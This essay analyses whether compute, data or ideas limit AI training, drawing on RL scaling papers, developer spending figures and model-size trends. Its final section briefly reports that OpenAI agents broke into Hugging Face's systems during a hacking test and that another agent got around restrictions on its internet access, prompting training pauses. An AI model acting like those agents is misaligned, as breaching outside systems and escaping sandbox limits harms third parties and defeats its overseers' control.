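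*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* examines how to divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, using chess, where the researchers could control all the data. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations, and then trained them on puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. Models that had seen more human games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. A test with mathematical text showed the same pattern, so reinforcement learning seems to make good pretraining more valuable rather than unnecessary.

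Early reinforcement learning runs were small compared with pretraining. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That would cost $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. They also report that OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. R1-Zero would have needed 27 times as much reinforcement learning compute to match its pretraining, so two tenfold increases would be more than enough.

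Spending as much compute on self-generated data as on pretraining would double the cost of a model. A model of a given size would then become affordable about five months later if affordable compute grows 5x a year, or two years later if only chips improve.

The supply of problems may be a harder limit. At 10 operations per parameter per token, 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for a model with 1 trillion active parameters to generate and learn from 100 trillion tokens. If the model makes 16 attempts at each problem and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, it can work through 625 million problems, counting repeats. Khatri and colleagues used 53,000 mathematics problems, and a run of this size would go through that set about 12,000 times. A developer would need millions of new problems with reliable checkers long before runs reached this size.

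### New abilities or old ones?

Reinforcement learning clearly raises the chance that a model solves a problem on the first try. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues questioned whether it lets models solve anything new. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved at least once, a measure called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them with more. According to *Slowdown After 2028*, this happened between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test.

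Both can be true. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts, while the trained model always solves one and never the other. Training has raised the average success rate from 1% to 50%. But with 1,000 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the improvement from training comes from a few token choices. A base model with 4 billion parameters wrote solutions to 120 competition problems. Wherever its preferred next token differed from the trained version's, they used the trained version's choice. This changed only about 4% of tokens but raised the success rate from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain.

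With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a successful solution, and training had made the model's answers somewhat less varied. When Zhang and colleagues used the base model's most likely token in the same places, the success rate reached only 14.7%, so the important choices were not simply the tokens the base model already ranked highest. A method that made all the base model's likely answers even more likely gave no consistent gain on these problems.

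Other results show that training can expand the set of problems a model solves. Cheng and colleagues measured the share of problems that models solved within 1,024 attempts. Training raised this share from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, but usually reduced it in mathematics. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the trained model used fewer strategies per question than the base model, an average of 2.7 instead of 3.2, but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers.

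That is weak evidence of new strategies, because a strategy that the base model uses 2% of the time is absent from 16 answers 72% of the time. The chess experiments allow a more direct check, since the researchers could see how likely each move was before training. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning made the model more likely to play correct moves that it had almost never played before, but it also made wrong moves more likely. For the larger models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed.

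*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can gain new abilities by becoming more reliable at basic steps. If a solution takes five steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. If training on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, it succeeds 59% of the time. A thousand samples from the base model would have had only about a 1% chance of including that solution, even though the model could sometimes get each step right.

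*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, a planned progression of training problems, can also take a model beyond what its base model can do. This would address the difficulty that a model gets no reward on problems it never solves. Khatri and colleagues found that a curriculum mainly made training faster and hardly changed the limit of the model's performance, but they measured average success rather than success after many attempts.

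Pretraining still seems to determine much of what reinforcement learning can achieve. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained small models to tell whether a string of 50 bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The models did no better than guessing during pretraining, then improved quickly with reinforcement learning. The paper's theory assumes that the pretraining data contains a few correct worked examples, so the model occasionally produces similar solutions and reinforcement learning makes them common.

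These results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses abilities it already has, and that this can make very unlikely solutions practical. However, the experiments that compare models before and after training are small. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, while the 100,000-hour run took 7,400, so longer training could produce more new behaviour than they observed.

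### Reinforcement learning on ordinary text

Ordinary text could provide far more training problems than people can write. The model reasons about what the next token might be before predicting it, and the real token serves as the answer. This is another way to use compute on a fixed corpus, but the model may learn more from it than from training on the same text again.

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 14 billion parameters by having it make eight attempts at predicting each token. The training tokens came from 4,428 mathematics problems with solutions, and only those that were hard for a smaller model to predict were used. On the hardest new tokens, accuracy rose from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%, and it kept rising with compute. The model also did better after later training on problems with checkable answers.

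The test is weak evidence about pretraining in general, because all the text was mathematical and the model had already learned to reason from a stronger model. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, started from a base model with 1.7 billion parameters and used a wider range of text. They rewarded each written thought according to how much it raised the probability of the real next token, whereas Dong and colleagues rewarded only an exact match. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model predict a longer segment of text instead of one token.

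Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied their method to one random token per document. The resulting model averaged 36.0% on mathematics and science tests, compared with 30.9% for a model that continued ordinary pretraining on the same text. It also outperformed a model that used the same compute to read 35 times as much text. They write that the gains compound with later training, but in their results the lead over continued pretraining shrank from 5.2 points to 2.6 after both models received the same further training.

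The compute required depends on how many tokens a developer selects. If each of eight attempts takes 1,000 tokens, each token of human text requires 64,000 operations per parameter, over 10,000 times as many as in ordinary pretraining. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, covering all 100 trillion usable tokens of web text would take 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP, six times the central guess for the largest run of mid-2030. If runs then grow only 1.4–1.8x a year, they will reach that size between 2033 and the end of 2035.

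Training on 1% of the tokens would take 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which the largest runs should reach in 2027. If a web page averages 1,750 tokens, training on one token from each page would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than Grok 4's training used. A leading developer could already afford that, but the published experiments stop at 14 billion parameters, so it would be risking the money on a method untested at that scale.

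## What do developers' choices show about which input is scarce?

A developer with another $10 million can rent more chips, or license text and pay experts to write examples. If the chips would improve its next model more, compute is the binding constraint; otherwise, data is. Outsiders can't make this comparison directly, but they can see some of what developers buy, ration and postpone.

### What spending can reveal

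A developer that spends well moves money towards whichever input gains more per dollar, until the gains are equal. At that point,

spending on compute ÷ spending on data = gain from 1% more compute ÷ gain from 1% more data

Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on compute and $50 million on data. Adding 1% more compute costs $10 million, and adding 1% more data costs $0.5 million. If the last dollar spent on each improves the model equally, 1% more compute must improve it 20 times as much as 1% more data. High spending on compute therefore shows that compute is worth buying, but not that data is plentiful, because the last dollar spent on data helps just as much.

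The equation also assumes that a developer can buy any amount of either input at a steady price. Web text doesn't fit this assumption, because most of it is free to copy but the supply is limited. Low spending on data could therefore mean either that developers have enough of it or that they can't get more.

### Compute bills and data bills

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts OpenAI's cloud computing costs at $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's at $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Figures for data are much harder to find. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* says OpenAI forecast spending $500 million on training data "this year" and less later, though it is unclear which year that meant. The $500 million is 3% of OpenAI's compute bill for 2025, or 1% of the roughly $50 billion it committed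 to compute for 2026.

For other developers, the accounts give only an upper limit on spending on bought data. Epoch AI divided the costs of MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that listed their shares in January 2026, into compute, staff and everything else. The last category must include bought data, along with marketing and rent. Anthropic's figures don't separate staff from other costs, so its limit is looser.

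| Developer and period | Compute | Bought data |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | perhaps $0.5 billion |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | under $2.9 billion |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $180 million | under $86 million |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $192 million | under $48 million |

All four developers spent at least twice as much on compute as on bought data, and probably far more. OpenAI's total leaves some room for doubt. It spent more than $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). About half of its compute spending, or some $8 billion, went to research and training, which leaves about $11 billion of the research and development total. Most of that probably went to staff pay, but it could include more spending on data than the forecast suggests.

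These accounts also understate what developers spend on data, because developers produce much of it with their own chips and staff. The compute figure includes the cost of running a model to rewrite documents or attempt problems for its own training, and the pay figure includes the time employees spend designing training tasks.

Some of the data developers use never appears in their accounts as a purchase. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with its model Claude to train MiniMax's own models on the answers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, mention the episode as one way for a smaller company to catch up. If the accusation is right, MiniMax considered those answers worth a large effort.

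### Most research compute goes to experiments

Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research and development compute with the cost of the final training runs for their released models. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

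The OpenAI estimate depends on two uncertain numbers, the write-off period for research compute and the cost of the final training runs. Press reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion as one year's share of research compute that OpenAI was writing off over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the research bill $2 billion. With three years, total spending would be $6 billion, and the final runs would account for about 8% of it. Most of the cost of the final runs is for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI probably trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the middle of those ranges gives about $400 million.

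MiniMax's share is even less certain because its video model Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu also measured spending instead of FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs make up a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Still, all three companies used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs. If a developer already knew the best way to train a model, it would need few experiments and could put most of its chips into one run. A company that follows the leaders should need fewer experiments, since it can copy what worked. MiniMax used a larger share of its research compute for final runs, which fits this idea, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI concludes that followers still need compute for experiments, even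 though copying reduces the amount.

### Why models stopped growing after GPT-4

Another hundredfold increase in training compute, like those leading up to GPT-4, would have put GPT-5 at 10²⁷ FLOP or more, but OpenAI probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Leading developers keep parameter counts secret, so outsiders rely mostly on compute estimates to infer that model size has stalled.

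A shortage of chips explains part of it. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs about 325,000 H100s, though 8-bit arithmetic could halve that number. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s at the end of 2024 for both research and serving users. Josh You of Epoch AI puts the minimum for such a run at 200,000 chips in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. He thinks it would have been irresponsible for OpenAI to tie up about half its chips for three months. The chips also had to be close together, and only xAI's Colossus site in Memphis seemed large enough.

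By the end of 2025, the same run would have taken only about a fifth of OpenAI's chips. If chips were the main obstacle, models should have started growing again in 2026.

But a lack of chips can't explain why OpenAI chose a base for GPT-5 with less pretraining than GPT-4.5. It had already trained GPT-4.5, probably by September 2024, with roughly ten times GPT-4's compute. In You's account, OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

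The cost of serving a large model explains this choice better. The computation for each token grows with the number of active parameters, and all the parameters have to fit into the memory of chips with fast connections between them. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, so half of its memory can hold 320 billion parameters at one byte each. A larger model has to run across several servers, which exchange data more slowly, so each answer takes longer and costs more. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips has about 14 terabytes, enough for 7 trillion parameters on the same assumptions, but it only began selling these chips around the end of 2024.

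Reinforcement learning made small models more attractive in two ways. A model that reasons at length writes many more tokens, both during training and for each user, so the compute needed per token matters more. Reinforcement learning also took little compute for what it achieved. An estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite suggests it was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. If so, R1-Zero's developer got that gain with less than 4% more compute, while pretraining would have needed 900% more. The comparison combines results from different models, and the gains were largest in subjects with checkable answers, but even a much smaller gain would have justified the extra compute.

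Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, expects pretraining to become worthwhile again once each gain from reasoning training requires a similarly large increase in compute. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI thought spending on reasoning training could keep growing at its then-current rate for little more than a year.

A shortage of data is the weakest explanation for the stall. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs 58 trillion tokens. The same run needs about 140 trillion for a sparse model trained on 120 tokens per active parameter. Usable web text contains only 100 trillion distinct tokens, but a developer could make up the difference with less than one extra pass over it. A shortage of text should also have made models larger, because a developer with a fixed corpus and growing compute can put some of the extra compute into parameters. Instead, the largest disclosed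 corpora more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while models apparently stayed about the same size. One would expect developers worried about serving costs to train smaller models on more text.

A shortage of good data for particular skills could still have mattered. For example, if GPT-4.5 lacked good programming tasks to train on, more web text might not have improved its coding much.

Outside analysts think models grew again in 2026. Their estimates for the pretraining of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview range from about 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic has not confirmed any figure. The analysts based these estimates on the chips Anthropic probably had, assuming that it used a typical share of them. Because this method assumes that more chips lead to larger models, the estimates can't be used as evidence that they do.

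### The argument that data has peaked

In a talk at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that data had peaked. He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so pretraining in its familiar form will end. In a 2025 paper on diffusion models, Mihir Prabhudesai's team similarly assumed that data, not compute, would become the bottleneck.

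The argument that text is the scarce input is strongest as a claim about what money can buy. A developer that needs more chips can pay more or wait a year, but it can't buy another hundred trillion tokens of human writing. Low spending on data is therefore not evidence that text is plentiful. The rush for chips is also consistent with a shortage of text, because every substitute for new text, from extra passes over existing text to reinforcement learning, uses more compute. The shift to reasoning training after 2024 is also what one would expect if pretraining was running out of good text.

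That claim was premature about the amount of text in 2024, though, since corpora kept growing the following year. A developer can also repeat its text a few times with little loss in performance, so a shortage would not stop it at first. Prabhudesai's team recommends a method that can take dozens of times as much compute as ordinary training. That makes sense for a developer with spare compute, but the leading developers had none in 2026 because customers were waiting to use it.

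### The argument that compute is short

In late March 2026, some of Claude's heaviest users used up their five-hour limits in 20 minutes. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that Anthropic also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions and lowered a default setting for how its model thinks. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant Codex each week rose to four million.

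Rationing is limited evidence of scarce compute because it also depends on what companies charge. A flat subscription has the same price however much compute a customer uses, so heavy users can cost the company more than they pay. The policy researcher Lennart Heim points out in the same article that higher prices would end the shortage, but companies seem to prefer limits so that everyone can use the product. Sora may also have closed partly for reasons other than compute.

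Anthropic's accounts, published in October 2026 before a planned sale of shares, are better evidence. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Shane Downing estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Serving customers cost $2.38 billion and brought in $16.29 billion, or almost $7 for every dollar spent on compute. Anthropic says that customers wanted more than it could supply and that all its work shares one pool of compute.

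Moving a dollar of computing from research to customers could therefore have earned several dollars immediately. Anthropic kept about two-thirds of its computing for research and other internal work, which suggests that it considers the last dollar of research computing worth at least that much. However, the $7 is an average, and additional customers might have paid less. Some of the internal computing also went to employees' use of Claude rather than to research.

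Anthropic has also committed to buying computing for years. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Downing totals all the deals in the filing at roughly $800 billion, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the same figure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower total, and the filing leaves Anthropic's own total blank. Anthropic can't cancel most of these deals unless a supplier fails to deliver, so it must expect to need far more compute than it has now. But much of the new capacity may serve customers, so the contracts are weaker evidence about whether compute limits training.

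### The argument that ideas and tasks matter more

Andrew Lohn, who argued in 2022 that AI would need better algorithms, thinks xAI tried to get results from Grok by brute force. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, he says, "Algorithms are hard, and money is costly, but easy." Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but was not clearly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

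The comparison between GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.6 Sonnet supports him too. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024, a little over half of OpenAI's total. If Anthropic made the better coding model with fewer chips, and both companies could use much the same web data, then methods, tasks or specialised examples must have made the difference. This is one comparison on one skill, and it relies on You's account of what OpenAI thought.

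Training tasks could become the scarcest kind of data, because very large runs would need millions of new problems with reliable checkers, which developers can't get by copying more web pages. If the tasks are poor, using more compute mainly makes a model better at those tasks.

But a developer can be short of ideas and compute at the same time. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, says developers need experiments to be sure of their algorithms before they commit to a large run. Those experiments use most of the research compute at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. A developer short of ideas may therefore want more chips to test the ones it has, and a developer short of chips will find good ideas more slowly.

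### A run that OpenAI could afford but postponed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had the money and chips for its largest planned reinforcement learning run, but it delayed the run for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused some of its other training for two weeks and kept the largest run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models again after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access.

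The hold on the largest run lasted weeks, which is short compared with the error in any forecast based on hardware and budgets. A longer pause would matter more, but competition makes it harder for a single company to choose one. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, Anthropic is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.
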